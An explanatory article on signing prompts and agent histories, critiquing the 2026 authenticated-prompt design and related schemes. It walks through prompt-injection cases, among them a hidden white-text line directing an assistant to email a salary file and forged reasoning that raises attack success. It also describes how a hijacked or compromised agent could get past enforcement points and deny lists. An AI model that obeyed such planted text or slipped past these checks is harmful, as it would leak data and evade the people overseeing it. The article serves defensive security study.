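# Cryptographically authenticated prompts and context for AI systems

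## What it means to authenticate a prompt or a context

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies increasingly use these models as agents that open files, send email and run other software for users. An agent's input includes the user's request (the prompt), a developer's standing instructions, and text from web pages, attachments and other programs whose writers the user does not know. Authenticating a prompt or a context means attaching a check value, usually a digital signature, to some of this text so that someone can later establish where it came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. That record of origin and handling is the text's provenance. Software updates, web sites and bank payments have carried such check values for decades. Unlike a payment system, however, a language model does not apply fixed rules to a message once the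 check has passed.

Suppose a manager asks an assistant built on such a model to summarise the company's quarterly report. Somebody has added a line to page 14, in white letters on a white page, telling the model to ignore the request and email the salary file to an outside address. The manager cannot see the line, but the software that extracts text from the file discards colour, so the model receives it and the assistant may send the email. This is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source gets a model to act on it as if the model's user or developer had given the instruction. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes the same attack in a job applicant's CV, where the planted line tells the employer's model to call the applicant the best fit for the post.

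### Why the model gets one stream

The weakness starts with how software assembles the model's input. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p || d), meaning that the application joins the data d to the end of the prompt p as one string, and the model F processes it. The model handles that string as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. The manager's request and the line on page 14 are therefore parts of the same sequence, and the model computes each next token from all of it.

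Older systems had the same flaw until engineers separated commands from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that callers could once whistle commands to a telephone switch because commands and voices shared a line. Engineers fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases were open to SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form field. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command before the visitor's text is added. That fix can't be applied to a language model because, as David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, under the hood "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated, and he would rather treat the model as an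 "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in models that map instructions and data into the same vector space with no enforced separation. The theorem leaves open how rare successful attacks could become, and it does not cover checks that run outside the model.

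Developers do put special markers around the system instructions, the user's words and the output of tools in a chat model's input, and they train the model to give each part a different weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much those markers matter. They asked an agent to summarise a web page, a task much like the manager's. The page contained a fake user command to upload a file of secrets, which the agent could reach on the same machine. The fake command alone worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model except one small open model, where it worked in 26%. When they added a passage that imitated the model's private reasoning and justified the upload, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

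Their explanation is that the models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds. In one test they wrapped an entire conversation in the user's markers, and the reasoning-style passages still registered inside the model as its own reasoning, with a probability of 85%. The models date from 2025, so the success rates may not carry over to current ones, but the mechanism matters for authentication because a signature pasted into the prompt would be one more marker. Checking a signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which a model does not do by reading, and an attacker can paste in a string that looks just as official. So ordinary code has to verify the signature, either before the text reaches the model or after the model proposes an action.

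### Fingerprints, keys and chains

The basic tool is the hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one comma in the quarterly report produces a very different fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and nobody has published two texts that share a SHA-256 fingerprint. But a hash alone shows only that two copies match, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who replaces both the report and the hash printed beside it.

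A message authentication code (MAC) relies on a secret key shared by the sender and recipient. The sender computes a check value from the key and the text, and the recipient repeats the computation and compares the results. Outsiders without the key can neither produce nor check the value, but the recipient can produce it as easily as the sender. A MAC therefore suits two parties who trust each other and is of little use for convincing an auditor.

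A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps a private key for signing and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. According to *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards institute NIST, this assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, since the signatory cannot easily disown it.

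Signing each entry in an agent's history separately would not reveal whether someone had removed or reordered entries. A hash chain addresses this by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. For example, suppose the assistant's log records two figures from the report, revenue of 412 and then costs of 365. A toy fingerprint rule could multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the new figure, and keep the remainder after division by 97, with an initial fingerprint of zero.

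| | Entry 1 | Fingerprint 1 | Entry 2 | Fingerprint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 412 | 24 | 365 | 49 |
| After the edit, recomputed | 472 | 84 | 365 | 35 |

If a forger changes 412 to 472 and leaves the rest alone, the chain breaks immediately, because the log still has 24 where the arithmetic gives 84. If the forger corrects that to 84, the break moves to the second entry, where the log has 49 and the arithmetic gives 35. To hide the change, the forger has to rewrite everything after it.

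And he can. The recipe contains no secret, so with write access to the whole log he can produce a forged chain, 84 and 35, that is perfectly consistent. What gives him away is a copy of the old final value, 49, somewhere beyond his reach: in an auditor's files, or under a signature whose private key he lacks. (The toy has a second weakness, in that revenue of 509 also gives 24. Real hash functions exist to make such coincidences impossible to find in practice.)

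None of this stops replay, the reuse of a validly signed message at a time or place it was not meant for. Suppose the manager signs an instruction in October to email the latest summary to an outside auditor. If somebody sends the same message again in January, after the auditor's contract has ended, the signature still passes because the message hasn't changed. To prevent this, the signer can include a serial number, an expiry time and the intended recipient in the signed text. The receiving software must then check the expiry time and recipient, and refuse any serial number it has already seen. These checks are easy to forget, and the added fields give no protection without them.

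### Four claims in the word "verified"

If a quarterly report arrives with a valid signature from the finance department and the assistant displays a green tick, a reader may take the tick to mean any of four things.

The signature establishes that the text has not been altered since it was signed. It also supports the claim that the text came from the finance department, but strictly it shows only that someone with the department's private key signed it. That person could be a thief, and someone has to vouch that the key belongs to the department in the first place.

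A valid signature does not establish that the signer has the authority to request a particular action. The finance department's key may be authorized for publishing revenue figures but not for sending the salary file outside the company. Enforcing that difference requires a policy, which is a set of rules about which parties may request which actions, and a policy enforcement point, which is ordinary code outside the model that checks each request against the rules and allows or refuses it. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) use "authenticated prompt" for a specific design that signs an instruction together with its permissions. They accept that their scheme cannot ensure the policies themselves are "complete or correct".

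A signature is no evidence that the text is true, or even harmless. If the line of white text was in the draft before the finance department signed it, the signature covers that line as well as the revenue figures. A valid signature may even do damage if the developer has decided that signed documents need less scrutiny than unsigned ones.

### From signed bytes to tokens

A signature covers an exact string of bytes. Between the sender and the model, several pieces of software have reason to change that string.

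The finance department signed the report as a file, including its fonts, page layout and white lettering. The application checks the signature, then extracts the text and passes on only that. This extraction is the first change to the report. The signature covers the original file's bytes, not the extracted text, so anyone who trusts that text is trusting the extractor.

The manager's typed request can travel further intact. The application signs it and sends it to the company's gateway, a server that logs and filters traffic on its way to the model's provider. The gateway can verify the request byte for byte. The provider may then add its own instructions, such as safety rules or tool descriptions, before the customer's, often without showing them to the customer. A chat template, a fixed pattern for laying out a conversation, then wraps each part in role markers. The manager's words may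 still appear unchanged in the result, but the signature now covers only part of the input the model gets, even when every party has behaved well.

Long conversations cause a worse problem. When a history outgrows the context window, which is the full sequence of tokens that a model processes when it produces an output, the software drops old passages or replaces them with a summary. If it drops the manager's early remark that nothing may leave the company, every remaining message still verifies even though the restriction is missing. A summary is new text written by a model, possibly one that has just processed the white line, so the original signatures do not cover it. A new signature would show who produced the summary, but not whether it is faithful.

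Security measures interfere in the same way. The defence in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) flags the tokens that look like an injected instruction, deletes them and rebuilds the text from what is left. That could well protect the manager, but the rebuilt text no longer matches any signature on the original.

Turning text into tokens poses little difficulty by comparison, since anyone with the same tokeniser and the same final text can repeat the step and get the same tokens. It is harder to establish what the final text was. A customer's signature can attest to what left the customer's machine, but evidence about what the model processed has to come from the provider's side. The word "context" can obscure this difference. Rajagopalan and Rao's authenticated context is the agent's stored history and state, which they expressly distinguish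 from the context window, so even a flawless hash chain over that history and state does not establish what went into the context window.

### One per cent, two hundred times

If the developer trains and filters until the white line works only 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The probability passes 50% at the 69th attempt. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% lowers the probability for 200 attempts to 18%, but with 2,000 attempts it is again about 86%. Making many attempts is easy when each is a line of white text in another document.

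The formula treats attempts as independent, which is an idealisation. Two hundred copies of one badly worded attack may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

An attacker who made a billion random guesses a second for a century would have about a one in 10^20 chance of forging a 128-bit MAC. Designers of signature schemes commonly aim for a similar margin, so that the best known attack needs about 2^128 steps.

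A security estimate based on the best known attack can become wrong when someone finds a better one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, on a candidate signature scheme called HAWK. For the smallest key size, it cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the private key from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that reduces the time from 585 years to under five minutes. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it from standardisation, as Universiteit Leiden (2026) reported.

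On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. The NSA had listed algorithms to look for, and from that list Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than anyone thought. These include P-256 and Ed25519, which are widely used for signatures. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency had already preferred the alternatives in earlier guidance. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough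 That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that the models found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, which favours Valsorda's reading.

Whether a signature is infeasible to forge therefore depends on the algorithm. "Infeasible to forge" remains a fair description of ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard from 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI state that their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. A separate Anthropic result describes a quantum attack on ML-DSA, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it poses no immediate threat. The description is now doubtful for Ed25519, and anyone who signs prompts with it should plan to switch. When a signature scheme fails, it fails for all its users, but they can move to another. No comparable replacement exists for a model that acts on 1% of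 planted instructions.

### Three things people mean by "non-deterministic"

People often summarize the gap between the two sets of numbers by saying that cryptography is deterministic and AI is not. This summary covers three separate facts about models.

Random sampling is the familiar reason that the same prompt can produce different outputs. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the manager who asks twice gets two differently worded summaries. An operator can switch this off by always taking the most probable token.

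Even then, two machines may produce different results. Computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Different chips add in different orders, and a single chip's order can change when it processes a different number of requests at once. The discrepancy usually doesn't affect the output, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. This makes it harder to check an output by running the model again.

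An assistant's susceptibility to steering doesn't depend on randomness. With sampling off and the order of every addition fixed, the white line can still get the salary file sent. If it does, it will do so every time the assistant receives that report under the same conditions. When Rajagopalan and Rao call agents non-deterministic, they mainly mean that an agent's path emerges from the model's reasoning and not from fixed code, which is closer to susceptibility to steering than to randomness. With sampling on, sending the same report again gives the attacker another chance, but with it off, 200 identical reports amount to one attempt. If that attempt fails, the attacker has to reword the line, though a wording that works once will keep working.

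## Authenticated prompts and authenticated context: the 2026 design by Rajagopalan and Rao

Rajagopalan and Rao accept that outsiders can steer a model with text, and they don't try to make the model resist. They let it propose any action, but apply an exact check before a tool (any program the agent can call, such as a file reader or a mail client) carries it out. They borrowed the idea from fail-stop processors, a 1983 design that wraps unreliable hardware in a checker.

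A companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), describes the underlying platform, including its signed tool calls, policy language and connections to nine agent frameworks. Rajagopalan, the lead author on both papers, works for MACAW Security, which builds the platform, so the test results below are the company's own.

### A prompt that carries its ancestry

An authenticated prompt is a record with five parts, P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ). The text is the instruction, the parent field points to the instruction the agent derived it from, and the policy lists what the instruction may access. The agent's software uses the agent's private key to sign a hash of the other four parts and some metadata, which produces the signature σ.

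When a user makes a request, the software creates a root prompt, which has no parent. It assembles the root's policy from the user's credentials and role, the company's rules and any restriction the user has stated, then signs the root with the agent's key. The manager who asks for a summary therefore signs nothing, and the root signature shows what the agent's software recorded as the manager's request. The companion paper adds a temporary key pair for each login session. This ties a call more closely to a user, but the platform still issues the key pair.

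Agents usually need several steps to finish a task. Before each tool call, the software derives a new prompt from an earlier one and copies the id, text and signature of both the parent prompt and the root prompt into it. The parent fields allow the chain to be traced upwards. The root fields preserve the original request so that a later check can compare it with what the agent is doing at that point.

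A policy has an allowed set A, a denied set D and constraints C, such as read-only access or a maximum number of calls. The derivation rule combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

A(child) = A(parent) ∩ A(tool) ∩ A(organisation)

D(child) = D(parent) ∪ D(tool) ∪ D(organisation)

The strictest version of each constraint applies. An action may proceed only if it meets the constraints and its resource is in the allowed set and not in the denied set.

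### The quarterly report in three derivations

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to summarise the quarterly report and mail the summary to the board, and adds that nothing may leave the company. The manager's rights cover the report, the salary file, web search and all mail. The restriction puts outside mail in the denied set. For simplicity, assume the company's general policy allows everything.

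| Prompt | Policy of the tool | Allowed set | Denied set | Still permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root: summarise the report, mail it to the board | none yet | report, salaries, web, internal mail, outside mail | outside mail | report, salaries, web, internal mail |
| 1: read the report | reader allows everything but web | report, salaries, internal mail, outside mail | outside mail | report, salaries, internal mail |
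| 2: calculate the margins | spreadsheet denies salaries | report, salaries, internal mail, outside mail | outside mail, salaries | report, internal mail |
| 3: mail the summary | mail client allows only mail | internal mail, outside mail | outside mail, salaries | internal mail |

The reader returns the report containing the white line, and the model follows the line's instruction and proposes mailing the salary file to an outside address. The software derives a prompt for this action, signs it and passes it to the policy enforcement point in front of the mail client. The enforcement point refuses because outside mail is in the denied set. Rewording the line would not change the result. Telling the model to build a forbidden file name from fragments would also fail, because the enforcement point receives the assembled name. For any action the policy forbids, this is much better protection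 than a filter that works 99% of the time.

Suppose the white line contains an instruction to send the salary file to everyone in the company. If the software derives the next prompt from prompt 1, reading salaries and sending internal mail are both permitted, and the message goes out with valid signatures. If it derives the next prompt from prompt 2, the enforcement point refuses the request, because the spreadsheet's policy had added salaries to the denied set. The outcome depends on which earlier prompt the software names as the parent. Some protocols have explicit points at which a new prompt begins. For the OpenAI and Claude interfaces, Rajagopalan and Rao let the user specify those points or have the software infer them from the session.

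The table also depends on the document reader's policy allowing mail, which is odd because a reader sends none. Most people would write a policy that covers only files. Prompt 1 would then have no mail permission, no descendant could regain it, and the enforcement point would refuse the manager's own email to the board. The companion paper gives an example in which one tool allows {A, B, C} and the next allows {B, C, D}, so the chain is left with {B, C}. If the two tools had no permissions in common, the chain would be left with none. A developer can avoid this by deriving the email directly from the root, but then the restrictions added during reading and calculating don't apply to it.

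### What the four theorems rest on

Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems about chains of derived prompts:

- Monotonic restriction: a prompt permits nothing that its ancestors did not permit.
- Transitive denial: a resource that one prompt denies stays denied in all its descendants.
- Bounded derivation: no chain grows beyond a fixed maximum depth.
- No privilege escalation: no descendant can reach a resource that the root denies.

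The proofs are short and, given the derivation rule, valid. Intersection never adds an element to the allowed set and union never removes one from the denied set, which gives monotonic restriction and transitive denial. The ban on escalation is transitive denial applied to the root. Bounded derivation instead holds because the software counts derivations and refuses to go past the limit.

The three set-theoretic results do not depend on cryptography. Rajagopalan and Rao overstate its role when they write that breaking these properties requires breaking signatures or hash functions. A signature stops somebody between the agent and the tool from swapping a narrow policy for a wide one, but it does not make the agent compute the intersection. A buggy or compromised agent could put any policy in a derived prompt and sign it with its own valid key. The theorems would not cover that prompt, since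 they assume that every child's policy came from the rule.

They also cover less of tool chaining than their names suggest. In one case from the appendix, an assistant looks up an employee, then her salary, and then emails the result. The stated defence is to ban email operations by including them in the denied set, because the sets list resources without regard to the data they contain. A policy that permits reading salaries and sending internal mail also permits doing one after the other. Detecting this sequence requires labels that travel with the data, which other designs enforce outside the model.

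### What the enforcement point checks

Whether the theorems' guarantees hold against a hostile agent therefore depends on the check at the tool. Rajagopalan and Rao claim "Byzantine resistance", meaning that the guarantees hold even if participants lie or misbehave arbitrarily. They list forging a parent's policy among the things that an agent with signing keys cannot do.

In their printed algorithm, the enforcement point looks up the caller's public key in a registry and verifies the signature on the call, and it denies the call if verification fails. It then intersects three policies, taken from the call, the tool's registry entry and the organisation's policy store. If the resource is in the combined denied set, or missing from the combined allowed set, the enforcement point denies the call. Otherwise it runs the tool and signs the result.

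The algorithm uses neither the parent's signature nor the root's. It also does not compare the policy in the call with the parent's policy, count the depth, look at a sequence number or apply the constraints. The surrounding text describes several of these checks, so MACAW's software may well perform them, but the algorithm as printed accepts the inherited policy that the caller supplies without verifying it. In the quarterly-report example, only the root policy bans outside mail. A compromised agent could sign a version of prompt 3 with an empty denied set, and the message would be sent because the mail client and the company both allow outside mail.

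A stricter enforcement point would have trouble doing the missing check using only what the prompt carries. Prompt 3 holds fields from prompt 2 and the root, but nothing from prompt 1. Up to depth two, the parent and the root are the only ancestors, but from depth three on, at least one ancestor is always absent. Even for prompt 2, the signature covers that prompt's policy and parent field, which prompt 3 does not copy, so an enforcement point cannot recompute the hash needed to verify the signature from prompt 3 alone. Perhaps the metadata holds the missing data, but the paper does not define its contents. An enforcement point could also fetch the older prompts from a log, but then the prompt would not allow the "self-contained verification" that Rajagopalan and Rao describe.

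They present the fixed amount of storage per prompt as an efficiency, and it saves very little. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a token for agents that keeps every delegation. At depth three it takes 1,512 bytes in one implementation and 1,696 in another, and a verifier can check the whole chain from the token once it has the root's public key. In Prakash's tests the verifiers refused all 100 attempts to widen a permission along the way. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, has the signature on each delegation cover the root signature and all earlier delegations, and the verifier must check every one. (In the first version all of these signatures use a single issuer's key, so they don't establish which agent made an entry.)

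*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), an experimental study of agents that delegate to other agents, distinguishes between the current caller's context, the authority inherited through the workflow, and the authentication of each request. The algorithm printed in Rajagopalan and Rao's paper authenticates the request but doesn't establish the inherited authority.

### The chained history

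Prompts are half of the design. The other half is the authenticated context, the agent's stored history and state. Each context belongs to one principal, meaning a user or an agent, and the software refuses updates from anyone else, so Alice's agent cannot write into Bob's history. The chain starts from a hash of the initial state, H(0). After each tool call the software computes

H(n+1) = SHA256(H(n) || σ || result)

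where σ is the agent's signature on the call and the result is whatever the tool returned.

A sequence number starts at zero and goes up by one with each call. The agent includes the current number in what it signs, and the enforcement point is supposed to refuse a request whose number does not match. This prevents an old instruction from being replayed, but it can cause failures when an agent makes several calls at once. If two calls both carry number 7, the first one to finish moves the count to 8 and the other fails.

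For every call, the software stores the agent's signature, the tool's signature and the hashes before and after the call. The tool's signature is necessary because the agent signs the call before the result exists. An attacker who changed the revenue in a stored result from 412 to 472 could recompute all the later hashes, but could not produce the tool's signature on 472. The attacker could still delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that verifies, unless another party holds the latest hash. The chain also does not hide the context, so an attacker could read a stored password without changing any hash, although Rajagopalan and Rao write that attackers cannot steal credentials stored in the context without breaking the chain.

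The context can also hold step attestations, which are signed statements that a named step in a workflow was completed. In the companion paper's finance example, the report tool runs only after the analysis tool has attested to its work, and the email tool only after the report tool has done the same, so an attacker cannot skip the analysis. In the manager's case, however, the analysis and the report do take place, so the email tool has the attestation it requires even when a hijacked model attaches the wrong file. Similarly, an attestation that customer data went through anonymisation shows that the anonymising tool ran, but some names may still be in the file.

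The design's most serious omission is that it does not stop poisoned text in documents the agent is authorised to read. In Rajagopalan and Rao's example of context poisoning, an attacker adds a line to the stored history stating that the user is an administrator. The chain exposes this because no signed call accounts for the new entry. The white line in the quarterly report, however, enters through an authorised call to the document reader. The reader returns the report with the line in it and signs that result, and the software hashes it into the chain like any other. H(1) is then a correct hash of a poisoned history. An investigator could use it later to show that the line arrived with the report, but the model has already read the line.

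*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, treats planted instructions as a problem of tracking influence. It recommends that a record distinguish trusted intent from untrusted content, but the hash formula has no term for that distinction.

Signing the prompts doesn't stop injections either, because the agent's software signs derived prompts created after the model has read the report. In *Setting Boundaries*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the user mrajagopalan wrote that the system signs intent before the model sees it, and that a model confused by an injection cannot forge the signatures. This is true of the root prompt, but the model doesn't need to forge signatures for derived prompts. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge this in the companion paper, where the enforcement point blocks a hijacked read of a credentials file "despite valid signature from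 the authenticated LLM" because the file matches a denied pattern.

Other designs set different limits on agents' role in signing. In the corporate reporting workflow of *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026), agents may propose actions but cannot create signatures or release signed payloads. Dalugoda keeps agents in the signing process but concedes that the protocol alone cannot detect when an injected instruction gets a legitimate agent to record a genuine delegation with a misleading description.

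### Rephrased attacks

In the main paper's example of a prompt injection, a document tells the agent to search a credentials file, and four barriers block the attempt. Rajagopalan and Rao argue that an attacker would have to defeat all four at once, which they call computationally infeasible. But the pattern filter, the enforcement point and the inherited policy all rely on the denied list, so a single missing entry would let the attack past all three. The fourth barrier verifies signatures, and a call from a hijacked agent passes that check.

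A rephrased attack can exploit a missing entry in a deny list. For example, a list that denies names containing "credential" does not cover a file called logins.txt. For such cases, an optional layer uses a language model to compare the derived prompt with the text of the root and score the drift between them from 0 to 1. One table in the paper classes this layer as "Advisory", but another gives "Crypto" as the guarantee against the same attacks. The cryptography here only protects the text of the root from changes, so a model still has to judge how far the new instruction has strayed from it.

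Rajagopalan and Rao describe the score as deterministic. Even if it is, determinism also helps an attacker who has found a wording with a low score. The hijacked action is also sometimes close to the request. The manager asked for a financial email to colleagues, and an email to colleagues with the salary file attached might score quite well. Elsewhere, Rajagopalan and Rao call the model "a measurement tool, not a security boundary". That seems to me an accurate description of what it can do, but it is hard to reconcile with the "Crypto" entry.

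The appendix also attributes one of its defences to a two-out-of-three vote among models, but the body of the paper lists voting among models as future work.

### Writing the policies

The design therefore relies heavily on its policies, and Rajagopalan and Rao call writing them the design's biggest limitation. They add that standard company rules, such as denying access to credentials, were effective in their tests.

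The companion paper introduces MAPL, a language for writing these rules. A MAPL policy has an identifier, lists of allowed and denied resources, and constraints that can limit the arguments of a call or require a step attestation. A policy can also extend another policy, in which case the intersection rule applies. In one example, a finance department extends the company's base policy to also require multi-factor login.

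That base policy allows every tool and every model call but blocks credentials. A salary file is not a credential, so under the base policy alone the white line would succeed. A call with a bad signature fails, but Rajagopalan and Rao specify that an absent policy adds no constraints, so if nobody has written a policy for the mail client, the mail client adds no restriction.

Rajagopalan and Rao claim that MAPL needs on the order of log M + N policies for M users and N resources, where older systems need M × N rules. The logarithm comes from the number of levels in an organisation chart, but each group within a level may need its own policy. For example, if 4,096 employees work in teams of eight, with eight teams to a department and so on upwards, the chart has four levels of groups but 585 groups (512 + 64 + 8 + 1). The software combines roughly four policies for one employee's request.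 With 100 resources, the total could reach 685 policies, still far fewer than 409,600 separate rules.

### The evidence

For the main design, Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection, no false positives and 1.8% overhead across six categories of attack, which they call exhaustive. The appendix lists 24 variants under a leftover drafting note to describe them briefly. In a footnote, they promise the full evaluation "upon acceptance". They do not report which models they used in the tests or how many times they ran each attack.

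The companion paper reports 174 test cases, again with every attack caught and no false positives. Rajagopalan and Rao created the cases by repeating 18 variants of 11 attack patterns across frameworks and configurations, so the clean record is weaker evidence than 174 independent attacks would provide. If the attacks were independent random draws from everything an attacker might try, zero failures in 174 would put the failure rate below 1.7% with 95% confidence. With 18 draws, the bound rises to 15%. Neither bound holds for an attacker who chooses his attacks. The main paper's threat model assumes the attacker knows the tools and policies, but neither paper reports a test in which somebody used that knowledge to revise a failed attempt.

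In the companion paper, the software rejects any operation that lacks a valid signature or fails to satisfy the policy. A perfect detection score by that standard shows only that the code enforces the policies it has. The salary file sent to all staff would meet both conditions, so the software would allow it. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge this limit in general terms, writing that their methods do not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. Measuring false positives requires legitimate requests, and neither paper gives a count of them.

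Rajagopalan and Rao also tested the platform against two reported incidents. They emulated an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser with a workflow that reads financial reports containing hidden instructions to leak credentials. Policies that denied access to credential files or restricted outside addresses blocked the attack in every configuration. In the other incident, malicious text in GitHub issues reached an agent through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The policies again denied access to credentials.

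The result is encouraging because many companies would have had these sensible rules anyway, but the people who wrote the policies knew what the attacker was after. The paper calls both incidents CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws, but it gives no catalogue number for Atlas. The number it gives for GitHub, CVE-2025-6514, appears to belong to something else. A digest by the security company Adversa AI lists it as a flaw in mcp-remote, a proxy tool, that let an untrusted server run commands on a user's machine.

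### What the checks cost

On an eight-core machine, Rajagopalan and Rao measured about 102 microseconds to sign a call, 89 to verify it, and under 15 to update the hash chain. Cryptography therefore adds about 0.4 milliseconds to a tool call in which both sides sign and verify, and a little over 1 millisecond in total to the three calls in the quarterly-report example, too little for a user to notice while waiting for a language model.

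A check by a language model takes 150 to 500 milliseconds, so running one at each of the three steps would add 0.45 to 1.5 seconds. This slow check handles rephrased attacks, so a company that turns it off to save time has only its policies to defend against them.

The measurements used 256-bit ECDSA, one of the elliptic-curve schemes now in doubt. Rajagopalan and Rao list the discrete logarithm, the mathematical problem behind these schemes, among the things an attacker would have to break. The design could use ML-DSA instead, but the signatures would be larger. A derived prompt carries its own signature, its parent's and the root's, which together take 192 bytes with ECDSA and at least 7,260 with ML-DSA.

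### Adapters and one-sided wrapping

Most schemes of this kind require many parties to change their software together. Rajagopalan and Rao avoid this with adapters of 200 to 500 lines of code each. An adapter wraps the functions that a developer already calls. For example, when the agent calls a search tool, the adapter intercepts the call, signs it and sends it to an enforcement point, which runs the original function if the policy permits. The developer's code stays nearly the same, and the underlying protocol does not change. The nine adapters cover MCP, the A2A protocol for communication between agents, the OpenAI and Claude interfaces, and five toolkits for building agents. MACAW has released four of the adapters as open source, so outsiders can inspect and attack those four.

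This lets one company adopt the system without waiting for anyone else, but it also means that the enforcement point often runs inside the same program as the agent. The companion paper assumes that an attacker who controls the application's logic cannot bypass the wrapped functions or corrupt the enforcement point, and compares doing so to compromising an operating system's kernel. Some of these programs are less well protected than a kernel. In Python, code can replace a library function while the program is running, and an agent that is allowed to execute code could open a network connection without calling the wrapped mail tool. Rajagopalan and Rao answer that the remote side verifies the call independently. That helps when the remote side also runs an enforcement point, which an ordinary mail server does not.

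Rajagopalan and Rao offer two arrangements for the model itself. One-sided wrapping covers only the customer's tools and passes requests to the model provider unchanged. They recommend it where the customer trusts the provider and mainly wants to control tool calls. It is adequate for that purpose because the enforcement point examines the proposed action wherever it came from. It does not prove anything about what happens at the provider, including which model ran and whether the reply is the one the model produced. The main paper's threat model assumes that providers return unmodified outputs.

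Two-sided wrapping adds signatures and an enforcement point for calls to the model. In the companion paper's diagram, the wrapper for those calls belongs to the customer's application and checks each request before it goes to OpenAI or Anthropic. The customer can use it to restrict which requests go out, but proving what the provider ran would require the provider to take part.

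## Source labels that the model itself is asked to respect

An enforcement point like the one in Rajagopalan and Rao's design checks what an agent does, so it cannot stop an attack that changes only what the agent writes. If the assistant follows an instruction in the white line to describe falling margins as healthy, the board receives a false summary by permitted internal mail. Several designs try to prevent this by marking trusted text inside the context window and prompting or training the model to obey only marked instructions. A model that always did this would ignore the white line when writing as well as when calling tools.

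### Secret words and secret tags

The simplest such mark is a secret word. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) uses the made-up word "toeowx" to mean "delete". One model rewrites the authorised user's request, so that "Please delete this file" becomes "Please toeowx this file". A second model turns "toeowx" into the real deletion command and a plain "delete" into an invalid one. The first model doesn't rewrite emails or web pages, so an instruction planted there to delete everything should end in an error.

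Despite the scheme's name, its secret word is a password rather than a digital signature, because it is the same in every request and does not depend on the rest of the sentence. It protects only the verb, so a planted passage that changed what "this file" refers to could redirect the deletion without the attacker learning the word.

Suo used ChatGPT-4 for the rewriting. It correctly handled every direct or reworded request, including those in other languages, and 96.67% of the requests that only implied deletion. Suo also tested ChatGPT-4 as the model that issues commands, and it carried out every signed request. In the same role, a fine-tuned version of ChatGLM-6B, a small open model, carried out between 73% and 100%, depending on the type of request. No attack succeeded against either model. But the percentages are consistent with groups of only 15 or 30 requests, and the attacks were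 ordinary unsigned orders to delete something. Suo did not test an attacker who tries to extract the secret word or get the model to output the real command by another route. The program that deletes the files is ordinary code that executes any valid command it receives, so enforcement depends on the model.

A developer can tell a model to ignore instructions in a document, but the document can contain an instruction to ignore the developer. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness by letting the model respond to every instruction and sorting the responses afterwards. For each request, the application generates five secret tags with HMAC, a standard way of building a MAC from a hash function. Two of them enclose the user's instruction and the outside text. The model puts the other three around its reasoning, its answer to the user and its response to anything else. A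 short program then extracts the answer to the user and discards the rest. For the quarterly report, the program should keep the summary and discard any response to the white line.

The tags in the published example have eight hexadecimal digits and change with every request, so an attacker who writes the white line in advance has about one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing a given tag. HMAC only supplies unpredictable strings here. The program looks for the right tag in the model's reply but never checks a tag against the text of the instruction, so it would not detect an altered instruction.

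Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of planted task: repeating a web address, answering an unrelated question and classifying a text. The ranges below cover all three.

| | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, combination of known attacks | 60–98% | 61–84% |
| FATH, same attacks | 0–4% | 0% |
| FATH, attack designed against it | 26–34% | 0% |
| Answer quality out of 10, without and with FATH | 8.31, 6.73 | 7.94, 6.91 |

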